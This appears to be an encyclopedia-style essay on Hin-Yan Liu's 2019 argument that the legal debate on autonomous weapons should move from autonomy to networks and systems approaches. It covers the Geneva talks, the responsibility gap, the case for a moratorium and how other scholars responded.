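# Hin-Yan Liu's networks and systems approaches to "autonomous" weapons (2019)

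## The debate on autonomous weapons before 2019

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Lawyers, philosophers, soldiers and diplomats disagree about whether such weapons could obey the law of war, who would be responsible for the harm they cause, and whether states should ban them. In 2019 Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, argued that the legal debate had stalled because it treated autonomy as the defining issue, and he proposed a networks approach and a systems approach instead. His proposal followed about five years of diplomacy in Geneva, and parts of it had already appeared in his earlier work.

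### The "select and engage" test

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers any system that, once activated, can "select and engage" targets without further intervention by a human operator. Oimann's *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023) traces much the same test to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The test considers only how targets are selected and engaged, so a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target.

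People in the field often classify weapons by the human's position relative to the decision "loop". With a remotely piloted drone, the human is in the loop and chooses each target. With Iron Dome, Israel's defence against incoming rockets, the human is on the loop, supervising a system that fires by itself and intervening if necessary. With an AWS in the full sense, the human is out of the loop.

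Weapons are hard to sort cleanly by whether they select and engage targets without human intervention. Israel's Harop is a munition that circles over an area, searches for targets that meet set criteria and destroys those it finds, so it seems to pass this test. Yet Oimann reports that, until recently, there was broad agreement that no system could select and engage human targets in a changing environment without human intervention. People evidently had a narrower category in mind than the test covers. Oimann's explanation is that a weapon causes real alarm only when it combines four features, each of which troubles diplomats little on its own: autonomy in the decision to attack, offensive use, human targets, and machine learning in place of fixed rules.

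International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, does not mention autonomy. Three of its rules carry most of the argument, and Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, discusses each of them:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
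- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** they must take care to avoid or minimise civilian harm, which includes calling off an attack when the target turns out not to be a military one.

Roboticists disagreed about whether machines could comply with the laws of war. Ronald Arkin thought that they might one day do better than soldiers, because they could combine many sensors, hold fire even when that put them at risk, and act without fear or anger. Noel Sharkey replied in 2008 that no existing system could tell combatants from innocents and that nobody had a metric for disproportionate suffering. Much of this dispute is about engineering, so technical progress could settle it.

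Engineering does less to settle the question of responsibility. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Andreas Matthias's 2004 idea of a "responsibility gap" to weapons. The argument is that nobody can be blamed for some harms, because it would be unfair to blame people for what they could not control and pointless to blame a machine, which has no consciousness and cannot suffer punishment. Oimann limits the gap to cases where a weapon does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. If a programmer sets a weapon to hunt civilians, the weapon is a tool and the programmer is guilty. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) brought the worry to a wider public by examining whether the programmer, manufacturer, commander or robot could be held accountable.

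### The talks in Geneva

In 2013 Heyns called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, and its parties decide by consensus. Informal meetings of experts followed from 2014 to 2016. In 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a more formal body open to all the parties, took over.

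By late 2018, more than two dozen states wanted a preventive ban. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed that August that the parties start negotiating a legally binding instrument. France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration. The United States, Russia and Israel held that existing IHL was enough. Under the consensus rule, any one of them could block a treaty, and the talks continued without producing one. Galliott and Forge judged that every meeting had disappointed all sides and that the experts had barely begun to examine the options for regulation.

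Much of the debate was about definitions, because the definition of an autonomous weapon would determine what a ban covered. British military doctrine of 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent. No weapon then met that standard, so a ban based on it would not have required its supporters to give up any existing weapon. A definition based on the ability to "select and engage" targets could include air defences that navies had relied on for decades. There was also no agreed example of an autonomous weapon. *Present futures* (2016), an essay by the legal scholars Nehal Bhuta, Susanne Beck and Robin Geiß, describes the autonomous weapon system as an "as-yet unrealized future potentiality" whose definition was still open to contest. The definition remains unsettled, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) offers another framework.

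The other phrase that dominated the talks was "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 put forward in 2013. It directly addressed the concern that humans would lose control of these weapons, and delegations could support it without agreeing on what autonomy is, though they could mean very different things by it. William Boothby, an authority on weapons law whom Liu discusses at length, allowed two ways of meeting the duty of precaution. A person can stay in the loop throughout, or can fix the time, place, objective and means of an attack beforehand and let the machine work within those limits. Boothby accepted that in the second case the limits have to remain valid until the operation ends. A street that was empty at launch, for example, may fill with people. The parties disagreed mostly about whether the second arrangement amounts to meaningful control. The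 United States avoided the phrase and spoke of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording from its own directive.

The arguments over autonomy and over control are both based on the assumption that the weapon and the human are separate, and that the task is to determine how independent the weapon is of the human.

### Liu's earlier work

Liu came to autonomous weapons from the study of impunity. According to his University of Copenhagen profile, *Hin-Yan Liu*, his book *Law's Impunity* examines the idea that ordinary legal processes may produce the impunity that people use the law to fight. The book's case study is the private military company, which fitted badly into existing legal categories. In the 2012 article, Liu extends the same suspicion to military machines.

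The debate starts from a contrast between tools and things that decide. Liu argues that weapons, from the arrow to the ballistic missile, have been inert objects that people use to do violence. Newer systems filter information, draw conclusions and either decide to use force or heavily influence that decision. Even where a drone has a human supervisor, that person's role may be limited to suspending or aborting an attack.

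International humanitarian law (IHL) has no exhaustive definition of "weapon", so Liu borrows a distinction from a US Defense Department working group. A weapon is the device that injures or destroys, while a weapon system also includes the components needed to operate it. A drone is strictly not a weapon, because it is a platform and its missile does the damage. It is not a combatant either, because the law grants that status and its humanitarian protections to persons. Liu declines to argue for robot combatants because the implications for IHL would be so far-reaching. He concludes that these systems fall between the two categories.

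Liu argues that the poor fit between autonomous weapons and existing categories matters because of how states review weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In practice, they can review a system piece by piece. Liu quotes Sharkey's account of the Predator drone, in which US military lawyers had separately approved the aircraft for surveillance and the Hellfire missile, and so saw no need to review the two together. Liu thinks this reasoning fails for systems with real autonomy, because the combination changes how force is used even though every component is familiar. He concedes in a footnote that the Predator is a weak example because people fly it by remote control. He would have states review the whole system, and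 review it again when its normal use changes, as happened when drones became the standard instrument of targeted killing.

Liu grants that Arkin may be right that machines could come to follow IHL better than people do, but he sees a separate problem with responsibility. He draws on the legal philosopher Peter Cane's distinction between prospective and historic responsibility. Prospective responsibility is a duty to behave in a certain way, and engineers can program something like it into a machine. Historic responsibility means answering afterwards for what one did, which can't be programmed. Punishing the machine makes little sense, and punishing the nearest human risks making that person a scapegoat, because the machine's own decision may have broken the causal chain between the person and the harm. Autonomous weapons could therefore lead to fewer breaches of IHL but less accountability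 for each one.

*What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post by Oxford philosophers on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, raises an objection that applies to this last step, though it is not explicitly aimed at Liu. The philosophers argue that such a weapon either is an agent in a morally relevant sense or is not, and that imagining something in between encourages designers and programmers to feel detached from the results. This does not refute Liu on the law, since legislators can create whatever intermediate category they like. But it does count against the idea of a broken causal chain. If the machine is not an agent, its "decision" is just another mechanical event, and it is unclear why that should relieve anyone of blame.

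Liu adds a further difficulty that does not depend on autonomy. The law takes what he calls an "atomized" approach to responsibility, looking for a definite entity to hold responsible for a definite effect. Military planners, meanwhile, had begun to think in terms of systems, networks and swarms. Liu quotes the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who describes agency in a network as "distributed, collective, and emergent", so that no single node controls what the whole network does. Liu does not develop the point beyond a few lines, but he already names the two framings of 2019, networks and systems.

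His evidence also points that way, perhaps more than he intended. To show that machines distinguish badly between civilian and military targets, he cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated Aegis system had marked the aircraft as an "assumed enemy", and the crew then authorised the launch. The case is a very good example of people and machines reaching a fatal decision together, but a poor example of an autonomous weapon, because humans took the final decision. The whole article is similarly loose in treating autonomous and remote systems together, even though Liu accepts that strictly remote ones raise few new legal questions because they are under full human control. Liu concluded that IHL as it stood was insufficient and that the two kinds of system might need a common category of their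 own, with new rules. He thought IHL could accommodate them if states agreed on how to classify them and how to allocate responsibility for their use.

Liu returned to responsibility in "Refining responsibility", a chapter of *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), which he edited with Bhuta, Beck and others. The book grew out of a workshop in Italy in April 2014. The chapter separates two types of responsibility issue that writers on these weapons had conflated. In a podcast interview, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Liu on Responsibility and Discrimination in Autonomous Weapons and Self-Driving Cars* (2017), he discussed a "circumstantial" gap and a "conceptual" gap, which are probably the same pair. Presumably, a circumstantial gap arises when somebody could in principle answer for the harm but the facts of the case prevent it, and a conceptual gap arises when the idea of responsibility applies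 to nobody.

On that reading, the 2012 article already contains an example of each. In one, hackers may have compromised a remotely controlled drone, so investigators cannot tell whether its operator was in control. In the other, no human made the machine's decision, so better forensics would not help as they would with the drone. The difference matters for remedies, and the interview covered two. One is to trace responsibility back to an earlier human choice, such as the choice to deploy. The other is strict liability, under which a party pays for harm without having been at fault. Strict liability can ensure that victims are compensated, but it does not establish guilt, so it does little about war crimes. In *From responsible robotics towards a human rights regime*, written with Karolina Zawieska, Liu takes the bleaker view that a lack of responsibility is, in theory, inherent in robotics,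 however conscientious its makers are.

### Widening the unit of analysis

Other scholars had also doubted that the single weapon was the right thing to study. The volume Liu co-edited includes *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology, and Jutta Weber, a sociologist of media. They begin by saying that killing in war is lawful only if those who kill can discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and that armed forces were spending more on automation just as telling them apart was becoming harder. They treat automation as the result of particular practices, in which people can intervene, rather than as an advance that simply happens. They trace the concept of autonomy from early cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, to the robotics of their own day, and they set out to expand the "frame or unit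 of analysis" of the debate. They openly wanted stronger arguments against automating weapons, but a wider frame does not by itself favour opponents of these weapons. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board had also looked beyond the single machine, and it concluded that no system is fully autonomous, any more than a sailor is, which makes the subject look less alarming.

The philosopher Samir Chopra made a similar argument in 2018. In *Thinking Of Autonomous Weapons In 'Systems' Terms*, he writes that a piece of metal is a knife because somebody uses it as one, and that a weapon is likewise a weapon only within a larger system. On his account, an autonomous weapon fires because of its software together with legal regulations, political imperatives and economic constraints. He compares it to the office computer, which looked like a personal device although the employer owned it, set the hours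 of access and kept the data, so anyone who judged it in isolation misunderstood it. Chopra would therefore ask who owns an autonomous weapon, who controls it, and whose priorities its operating procedures contain. He answers the promise of more humane warfare through precision well by pointing out that precision spares civilians only if the people in charge want it to. But his argument applies to every weapon, so it does not help a lawyer determine what, if anything, autonomy adds. He himself points out that a political command can ground the deadliest bomber, and that was as true in 1945.

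Network-centric warfare, a doctrine that US officers and defence analysts developed in the late 1990s, connects sensors, commanders and weapons through shared data links, so that a force draws its strength more from the connections than from any one ship or aircraft. For example, a drone may detect a vehicle, software on a distant server may label it hostile, an officer elsewhere may approve the strike, and an aircraft from another location may carry it out. That chain may contain no autonomous weapon under the "select and engage" test, yet the officer's approval may rest almost entirely on a label the officer cannot check, which was roughly the position of the crew of the *Vincennes*.

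On 15 and 16 November 2018 the Centre for International Law, Conflict and Crisis, Liu's research centre in the Copenhagen law faculty, held a conference titled "Artificial Intelligence in Warfare. Beyond Killer Robots – Networked Artificial Intelligence Disrupting the Battlefield". One paper from the conference, *Shifting From Autonomous Weapons to Military Networks*, appeared alongside Liu's article in the first 2019 issue of the *Journal of International Humanitarian Legal Studies*.

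## The argument of the 2019 article

In *From the Autonomy Framework towards Networks and Systems Approaches*, Liu (2019) begins by arguing that the legal debate on "autonomous" weapons has stagnated and has probably reached the "hard limits of legal doctrine". He blames what he calls the autonomy framework, the habit of treating autonomy as both the new and the defining feature of these weapons. He argues that his two alternatives, the networks and systems approaches, raise harder legal questions and support a moratorium on deployment.

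### Between agent and object

Law mostly sorts the world into agents, who have duties and answer for breaking them, and objects, which agents make, own and use. Liu argues that autonomy puts a weapon in a "legally liminal zone" between the two. If the weapon were simply an object, like a rifle, its user would answer for what it did, and if it were an agent, it could answer for itself. In Liu's account, the familiar legal questions arise because it seems to be a bit of each: how far anybody controls or influences it, who is responsible when it kills the wrong people, who pays, and whether a decision to kill that no human takes can comply with IHL.

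Liu had already placed autonomous weapons between weapons and combatants in 2012. The 2019 article adds that the difficulty is a product of the framing. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, by Liu, Maas and colleagues, cites the article for a general version of this point, that intelligence and similar traits still dominate definitions of AI and that these definitions heavily influence which legal challenges people notice. For example, a lawyer who defines a weapon by its independence from humans will find problems about independence, but would presumably find different problems if they defined it by its data links.

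This explanation of the stalemate is only partly convincing. In Geneva, any state that opposed new law could have used the consensus rule to block a treaty on networks just as easily. Liu's diagnosis fits legal scholarship better, since nobody has a veto there, and writers were still discussing the responsibility gap more than ten years after Sparrow applied it to weapons. But a scholarly debate can also become repetitive because the positions are clear and the remaining disagreement is about facts or values, which a new framing would do little to resolve.

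### Networks and systems

Liu presents the networks approach and the systems approach as alternative framings of the "same underlying technology", not as descriptions of a later generation of weapons. He names both in the abstract but does not define them, so the definitions that follow are reconstructions from his other work and that of his Copenhagen colleagues. He may have distinguished the two approaches differently.

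The networks approach probably concerns which sensors, programs, people and weapons exchange information, and how the output of one limits what the next can do. The keywords of the accompanying editorial in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Liu, Van Rompaey and Maas, 2019) include "Networks" and "Internet of Things". In 2012 Liu had already borrowed Coeckelbergh's idea that agency in a network is spread across its members. Van Rompaey's companion article, *Shifting From Autonomous Weapons to Military Networks*, is more hopeful than Liu's about adapting IHL, but it illustrates how a focus on networks draws attention to technology's influence on human decisions. On this approach, a program that never fires a weapon matters because of what it leads a commander to believe.

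The systems approach looks at the behaviour of the whole, including what engineers call emergent behaviour, which nobody could find by inspecting the connections one at a time. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a road while every driver in it is trying to go forwards. In an army, the whole would include procedures, training, deadlines and the way the force learns from earlier strikes. Liu and colleagues reason this way when they list the legal issues that autonomous weapons share with other uses of AI, including cascades of unanticipated accidents and the structural effects of deploying a technology. They also warn of second-order effects, in which a technology upsets a legal balance indirectly, even where it poses no obviously new question.

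The network and the system can change independently. Suppose an army rebuilds its targeting network with new drones and servers but still makes its officers approve the same number of targets an hour. The network is different, but the system may fail in the same way as before. If the army instead keeps all its equipment and doubles the number of targets officers must approve each hour, it changes the system but not the network.

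### Problems and mysteries

Liu calls the questions about autonomy, which have been debated for more than a decade, the easiest set because they at least take the form of legal problems. The networks and systems approaches seem to him to touch on "legal mysteries", for which law and regulation have no ready response. The wording recalls Noam Chomsky's distinction between problems, which people can approach with ideas they already understand, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when someone first posed them.

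"Easy" seems to mean that lawyers know what an answer to the autonomy questions would look like, even though they haven't settled on one. When an autonomous weapon destroys the wrong building, legislators can make the manufacturer, the state or whoever ordered the deployment pay, with or without proof of fault. They may argue for years about which rule is best, but each of these is recognisably a rule. It is much less clear what would count as holding a network responsible, or how a lawyer should review a weapon whose behaviour depends on whatever the army connects to it next year.

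Liu and colleagues discuss deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, as a civilian example of the same contrast. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography, and California passed a law on their use in elections. Both laws treat a fake as an injury to a particular person or campaign, which is a legal problem in Liu's sense. They suggest that the deeper threat may be that the public stops trusting recordings altogether, so that a politician caught on a genuine tape can dismiss it as a fake. Banning particular fakes doesn't restore that trust, and it is hard to think of a law that would.

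They also argue that solving the easy problem can do harm. Law can accommodate a superficial difficulty, but it can't fully deal with a structural one alone, and a legal fix may entrench what remains. They think lawyers are especially prone to this mistake because their training teaches them to close gaps and restore the previous balance. The worry is that states could agree on an excellent liability rule for autonomous weapons, leave networked targeting unchanged, and believe they had dealt with the matter.

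Liu draws the contrast less sharply in later work with Maas. In *Solving for X?* (2021), they call problem-solving necessary but insufficient for governing AI, and propose adding "problem-finding" research. Problem-solvers either carry on as usual or work through puzzles of governance, while problem-finders look for developments that could disrupt governance and chart where society is heading over the long term. In this scheme, the autonomy debate looks like puzzle-solving. The networks and systems approaches look like attempts to find disruptive developments, which is less daunting than answering a mystery.

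### One strike under three framings

An invented example, which is not Liu's, makes the framings easier to compare. A program uses data from drones and intercepted phone signals to rank buildings by how likely an enemy commander is to be inside. An officer has an hour to review the top forty, or ninety seconds each, and approves thirty-eight. A guided munition flies to the coordinates of one approved building and destroys it, but the building is the home of a family who had bought the commander's old phone.

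This chain is an ordinary one. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* describes armed forces using such software as one part of a "multi-layered" process of deciding on force. In an article announced in the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021), Klaudia Klonowska argues that these programs can play a critical role in the chain even when they do not carry out the strike.

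A lawyer working within the autonomy framework would look for a point at which a machine selects and engages a target by itself, and would not find one. The program recommends a target, the officer approves it, and the munition flies to the approved coordinates. Under this framework, the strike therefore involves no autonomous weapon. IHL still applies in full, and the lawyer can ask whether the officer did everything feasible to check the target, but an officer using a paper map would face the same question.

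Under the networks approach, an investigator would trace the phone number. An analyst had correctly linked it to the commander in March. An engineer decided how much weight a phone match should carry. A designer built a screen that showed the officer a score but not the age of the data behind it, and she relied on the score because she had been trained to. Each of them did a defensible job, and the family died because of how their work combined. Additional Protocol I places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This clearly includes the officer, although she knew less than anyone else about where the score came from. It is hard to say who else it includes. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises when a machine makes the decision, but here several people each made a small part of it.

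Under the systems approach, the investigation would cover the whole campaign. Because the program produces targets quickly, headquarters comes to expect forty an hour, and an officer who rejects ten of them looks slow. After the strike, the database records the building as a commander's residence, since no survivor can correct it, and engineers use that record to train the next version of the program. Lawyers assess the proportionality of each attack separately, so every strike could pass review while the campaign as a whole empties a district. Replacing the officer would not prevent that result, which nobody chose.

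Many of these problems have ordinary fixes, which counts against Liu's argument. An army can show the date of the data on the screen, give the officer ten minutes for each target, and stop treating a completed strike as proof that the target was correct. Those changes would leave two more mysterious questions: who is responsible for a harm when each person's contribution to it was reasonable, and how anyone could establish what the whole system will do before using it in a war.

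### The case for a moratorium

Liu argues that any adequate legal response has to take account of both approaches, and that lawyers should not set them aside because they are difficult. He argues that pursuing them leads to "powerful converging arguments" for a moratorium on the deployment of AWS. Heyns had already called for moratoria, so Liu's originality lies in his reasons for one.

The reasoning is probably as follows. A state should use a new means of warfare only if it can judge beforehand whether the use would be lawful, and can hold somebody responsible afterwards if it was not. If a weapon's effects depend on the network around it, there may be no particular person to hold responsible. If they depend on the behaviour of a whole system, a review of the weapon can't establish what it will do. States do not currently meet both conditions, so they should suspend deployment until they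 do.

The article's arguments about networks and systems both assume that a state should not deploy what it cannot review and answer for. Having two arguments therefore helps less than it seems to. A reader who doubts the claim about networks may still accept the claim about systems, but a government that thinks it only has to do its best with existing law will reject both.

### A halt or more legal work?

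Lawyers could accept Liu's whole argument about mysteries and conclude only that they have more work to do. International law does not generally forbid things its makers failed to foresee. It also has some provision for cases that no treaty covers. Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, people in war are still protected in such cases by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

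The duty to review new weapons offers a more practical route. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that Article 36, which is not limited to weapons, is one of the few rules of IHL that also apply in peacetime. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) discusses Article 36 too, and asks whether lawyers are right to concentrate on weapons when diplomats have no suitable forum for decision aids. If Article 36 covers such aids, a state could review the ranking program together with the munition, and a moratorium might be unnecessary.

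Liu replies, reasonably, that an Article 36 review can only apply existing law. If that law has no rule covering a certain kind of harm, the system will pass, and more reviews would just produce more approvals. Deployment can also make the later legal work harder. Liu and colleagues complain that lawyers who wait for the technology can only respond in ways it has already determined. The problem is especially acute in international law, because state practice helps to form customary law. After ten years of networked strikes, the governments that carried them out could cite their own conduct as evidence of what the law allows.

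A moratorium also has risks. If Arkin is right that machines could spare civilians whom frightened soldiers would shoot, a moratorium would lead to more deaths, and any state that ignored it might gain an advantage over those that complied. The lack of a ready legal answer is therefore not enough to justify a moratorium. Liu also needs to show that the possible harm from these weapons is grave and hard to reverse, and that a pause would help people find the answers.

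The word "mystery" is awkward for Liu because a moratorium needs answers in order to end. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and most of that work resumed after participants at the Asilomar conference of February 1975 agreed on ways to contain the organisms. The halt ended because biologists could find an answer to the question. If networks and systems raise mysteries in Chomsky's sense, legal work cannot resolve them, and the moratorium becomes in effect a ban. Liu's case is much stronger if "no ready response" means no response yet.

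### What the moratorium would cover

Liu puts "autonomous" in inverted commas in his title, yet he supports a moratorium on AWS. If its drafters used the "select and engage" test, the moratorium would not cover the strike on the family's home. If they used a test of connection instead, it would cover nearly every modern armed force, since a destroyer that receives a radar track from another ship is part of a network, and few governments would sign it. Maas, in *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?*, warns that efforts focused narrowly on meaningful human control over LAWS may be bypassed as the technology changes, and a narrow moratorium would have the same weakness.

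Liu could answer that an imperfect description can still pick out the right thing. Sailors who thought whales were fish could have agreed to stop hunting them. A legal text needs a workable definition, which doesn't have to express what matters most about the things it covers. The "purpose-driven definitions" of *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* would fit this reply, since a definition for a moratorium need not be the one that engineers or philosophers want.

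Drafters could also define the technology by what it does. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) focuses on LAWS that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. A moratorium that used this test, and extended it to software that only proposes targets, would cover the ranking program but not every radar. It would also restrict armed forces far more than a moratorium on AWS does.

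Even with better drafting, Liu's remedy would not match his reasons. If the problem lies in networks and systems, his reasons support suspending all networked targeting, whether or not the chain ends in an autonomous munition. The best reply is that an autonomous munition makes a bad network worse. An officer with ninety seconds for each target is a weak check, but she did reject two of the forty, and she might have rejected the family's home if the screen had shown her a date. Without her, a mistake anywhere in the network could lead to a strike that nobody had reviewed. A moratorium on AWS would at least keep that check in place while lawyers worked on the rest. This is a reasonable defence of the moratorium, but it treats autonomy as considerably more important than Liu wanted to.

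## How scholars received and developed the idea

Few scholars have cited Liu's article, but many have worked on the questions it raised. His closest colleagues published alongside him in 2019 and were more hopeful than he was about what the law could do.

### The companion papers

Liu and colleagues introduced the papers in a twelve-page editorial. Its title repeats the Copenhagen conference's claim that networked AI was disrupting the battlefield, but adds a question mark.

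In *Shifting From Autonomous Weapons to Military Networks*, Léonard Van Rompaey argues that people persistently imagine an autonomous weapon as a replacement for a human soldier, and so expect it to have a body and an individual mind, neither of which matters legally. A program that runs on several servers and sends target lists to a headquarters has no body or individual mind. Anyone looking for a robot soldier will overlook it, although it may have more influence on who dies than any machine on the battlefield. This picture of a robot soldier was common. Another article in the same issue was called "Controlling the Autonomous Warrior", according to the contents list in *New Issue* (2019), a blog post announcing the issue.

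Van Rompaey's remedy is to study how technology interacts with people and influences their decisions in war. He calls this a "network-centric sociotechnical systems perspective", where a sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and machines. Liu treats networks and systems as two approaches, but Van Rompaey combines them, so even someone working closely with Liu apparently did not consider the distinction essential.

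Van Rompaey and Liu criticise the same debate but disagree about what follows. Van Rompaey thinks the network perspective is more accurate than the usual one and more practical for adapting international humanitarian law. In *From the Autonomy Framework towards Networks and Systems Approaches*, Liu finds that a similar shift raises questions the law cannot readily answer.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Van Rompaey complains that lawyers examine too little technology, while Liu is concerned with what they can do after examining it. A legal adviser who follows Van Rompaey will look at the targeting program as well as the missile, and may find a defect the army can repair, such as a screen that hides the age of the data. But she still won't know whom to hold responsible if every part worked as it should.

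The rest of the disagreement is about how much the human decision matters. Van Rompaey keeps it at the centre, and IHL already addresses the people who decide, so lawyers can ask what those people must know before they act. Liu, if his networks approach resembles his 2012 remarks on distributed agency, gives up the search for one decision that matters most. Van Rompaey's version is easier to use and is probably right about strikes in which an officer really decides, but it is less useful where the officer's approval is a formality.

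Matthijs Maas was more concerned with how long any rule would last. In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?*, he distinguishes two ways in which military AI can disrupt international law. Direct disruption occurs when a new capability does not fit any existing legal category, as Liu says of autonomous weapons. Indirect disruption occurs when a capability changes the risks, or the incentives or values of the states developing it. Lawyers who look only for gaps in the legal categories would miss indirect disruption. For example, software that finds missile launchers quickly may fit the existing categories and still give each side a reason to strike first.

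Maas compares three approaches to governance that could survive innovation. Each has shortcomings, and he offers no definitive blueprint. His conclusion is more modest than Liu's, but indirect disruption gives Liu a better reason for a moratorium than the gap between agent and object does. States can suspend deployment before their incentives change, but would find it much harder to reverse that change later.

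### Who cites the article

A December 2024 copy of the University of Copenhagen's research portal showed six citations of Liu's article in Scopus, a database of academic publications, which is few for five and a half years. It showed the same number for Van Rompaey's article. Scopus misses many books, theses and policy reports, so the true figures are probably higher. Liu co-wrote at least one of the citing works, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, which uses the article for its point about definitions.

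Liu's 2012 article may have remained better known than his 2019 one. In November 2019, the LAWS & War Crimes Project (2019) at Geneva's Graduate Institute compiled a bibliography that includes the 2012 article but not the 2019 one. This is weak evidence, because the 2019 article was only five months old.

Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, which had published Liu in 2012. It cites Van Rompaey for the point that autonomous weapons are not one-to-one replacements for soldiers. None of its 114 notes refers to Liu, whose 2019 article ends on the page before Van Rompaey's begins.

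Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, nevertheless shares part of Liu's diagnosis. He argues that diplomats were wrong to try to define LAWS. Earlier arms control treaties relied on counting hardware, but engineers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, and an inspector can't tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on human input. Sauer also quotes Maya Brehm, who wrote in 2017 that some components of such a system are intangible and may be far apart, so that it is "far from clear" where the system begins and ends.

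Brehm's point is close to the networks approach, and she made it two years before Liu's article appeared. Suchman and Weber called for a wider unit of analysis in 2016, and Chopra described weapons in systems terms in 2018. A later scholar whose argument resembles Liu's may therefore not have been influenced by him.

Sauer does not take the idea as far as Liu does. He divides an attack into steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage, and concentrates on selecting and engaging the target because he thinks giving up human control there causes most of the effects under discussion. A footnote refers readers to the magazine article "The Killer Algorithms Nobody's Talking About" for autonomy at the earlier steps. But the fatal mistake in the example of the family who bought the commander's phone happened at one of those earlier steps.

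Sauer also explains the diplomatic deadlock differently, arguing that diplomats lacked suitable language for the issue and that states saw too much military value in autonomy to give it up. Liu's framings might help with the language, but they would not reduce the military value.

### From mysteries to problem-finding

Liu went on to write about the governance of AI in general. In *Solving for X?*, he and Maas divide research on governance into four levels. Applied to autonomous weapons, the levels might look like this:

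- Level 0, business as usual: lawyers review a new drone under the existing rules.
- Level 1, puzzle-solving: lawyers work out who is liable when the drone attacks the wrong target.
- Level 2, disruptor-finding: researchers look for developments that could make those rules irrelevant, such as targeting software that formally leaves the final decision to a person.
- Level 3, charting macrostrategic trajectories: researchers ask where automation is taking warfare as a whole, and which outcomes states should seek or avoid.

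Liu and Maas give five reasons why problem-solving at the first two levels is inadequate for AI, but they treat it as a complement to problem-finding at the last two. They also discuss how each level can fail in its own way and how earlier choices within a level can constrain later ones.

The upper levels may correspond to the mysteries of the 2019 article, but the connection is uncertain. The abstract of *Solving for X?* mentions neither mysteries nor the weapons article, and relies instead on the idea of "wicked problems". This term from planning theory describes problems with no agreed formulation and no final solution, such as urban poverty. People can still manage a wicked problem well or badly, whereas nobody would know how to begin managing a mystery in Chomsky's sense.

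If Liu came to see networked weapons as a wicked problem, his case for a moratorium became stronger, because states could make some progress while it lasted. The closest thing to a mystery in the later framework is what he and Maas call the "Governance Goldilocks Zone", which concerns the conditions under which governance is possible at all. Some questions about AI presumably fall outside it.

### People, layers and human control

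Several positions in the wider literature count against Liu, though the scholars who hold them may not have had him in mind. The legal scholar Tim McFarland focuses on the people who develop and use a system. A weapon has no legal duties, however sophisticated, so a lawyer should ask which human decisions shaped its behaviour. Autonomy moves some of those decisions from the battlefield to the laboratory, where engineers may make them years earlier. On this view a weapon is always an object and cannot fall between agent and object. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood agree that machines only "execute processes" and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to law or ethics.

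Liu could reply that finding the people does not establish what they are responsible for. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how everyone involved can say that somebody else is responsible. The designers say they built only an early framework, the data scientists that they just chose the best metrics, the managers that they relied on experts, and the operator that the system acted by itself. Some of these people may be making excuses, and McFarland's approach is a good way to catch them, but they may all be telling the truth.

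Hughes argues in the "layers of control" thesis that current law is mostly sufficient. For a weapon, the layers might include design limits, testing, legal review, the commander's orders and the operator's power to abort. No layer has to be perfect, because later layers can prevent errors that get past earlier ones.

Layered checks work well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks misses one error in ten. If the checks are independent, one error in ten thousand gets past all of them. If they all rely on the same out-of-date phone record, an error that gets past the first will probably get past the others, and the rate may stay close to one in ten. Networks make such shared failures more likely because they give everyone the same information. Hughes could answer that the law can require at least one check to use an independent source. That is a good answer, and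 it makes part of Liu's mystery an ordinary legal problem again.

Longo makes a related point that counts against Liu more directly. Drawing on Merel Ekelhof's 2019 analysis of military targeting, he observes that even without autonomous systems, armed forces divide control among many people, so no single person controls the whole process. Distributed responsibility is therefore an old feature of war. Liu would have to show either that modern networks make it much worse or that the law never dealt with it properly. The second claim seems at least as plausible as the first.

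Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose specifying human control instead of trying to define autonomy. They want a human to be able to prevent a failing weapon from carrying out an unlawful attack, to be someone a court could hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions affecting people's lives. The level of control required would depend on the weapon and the setting. The strictest level would apply by default, and states could relax it only by agreement.

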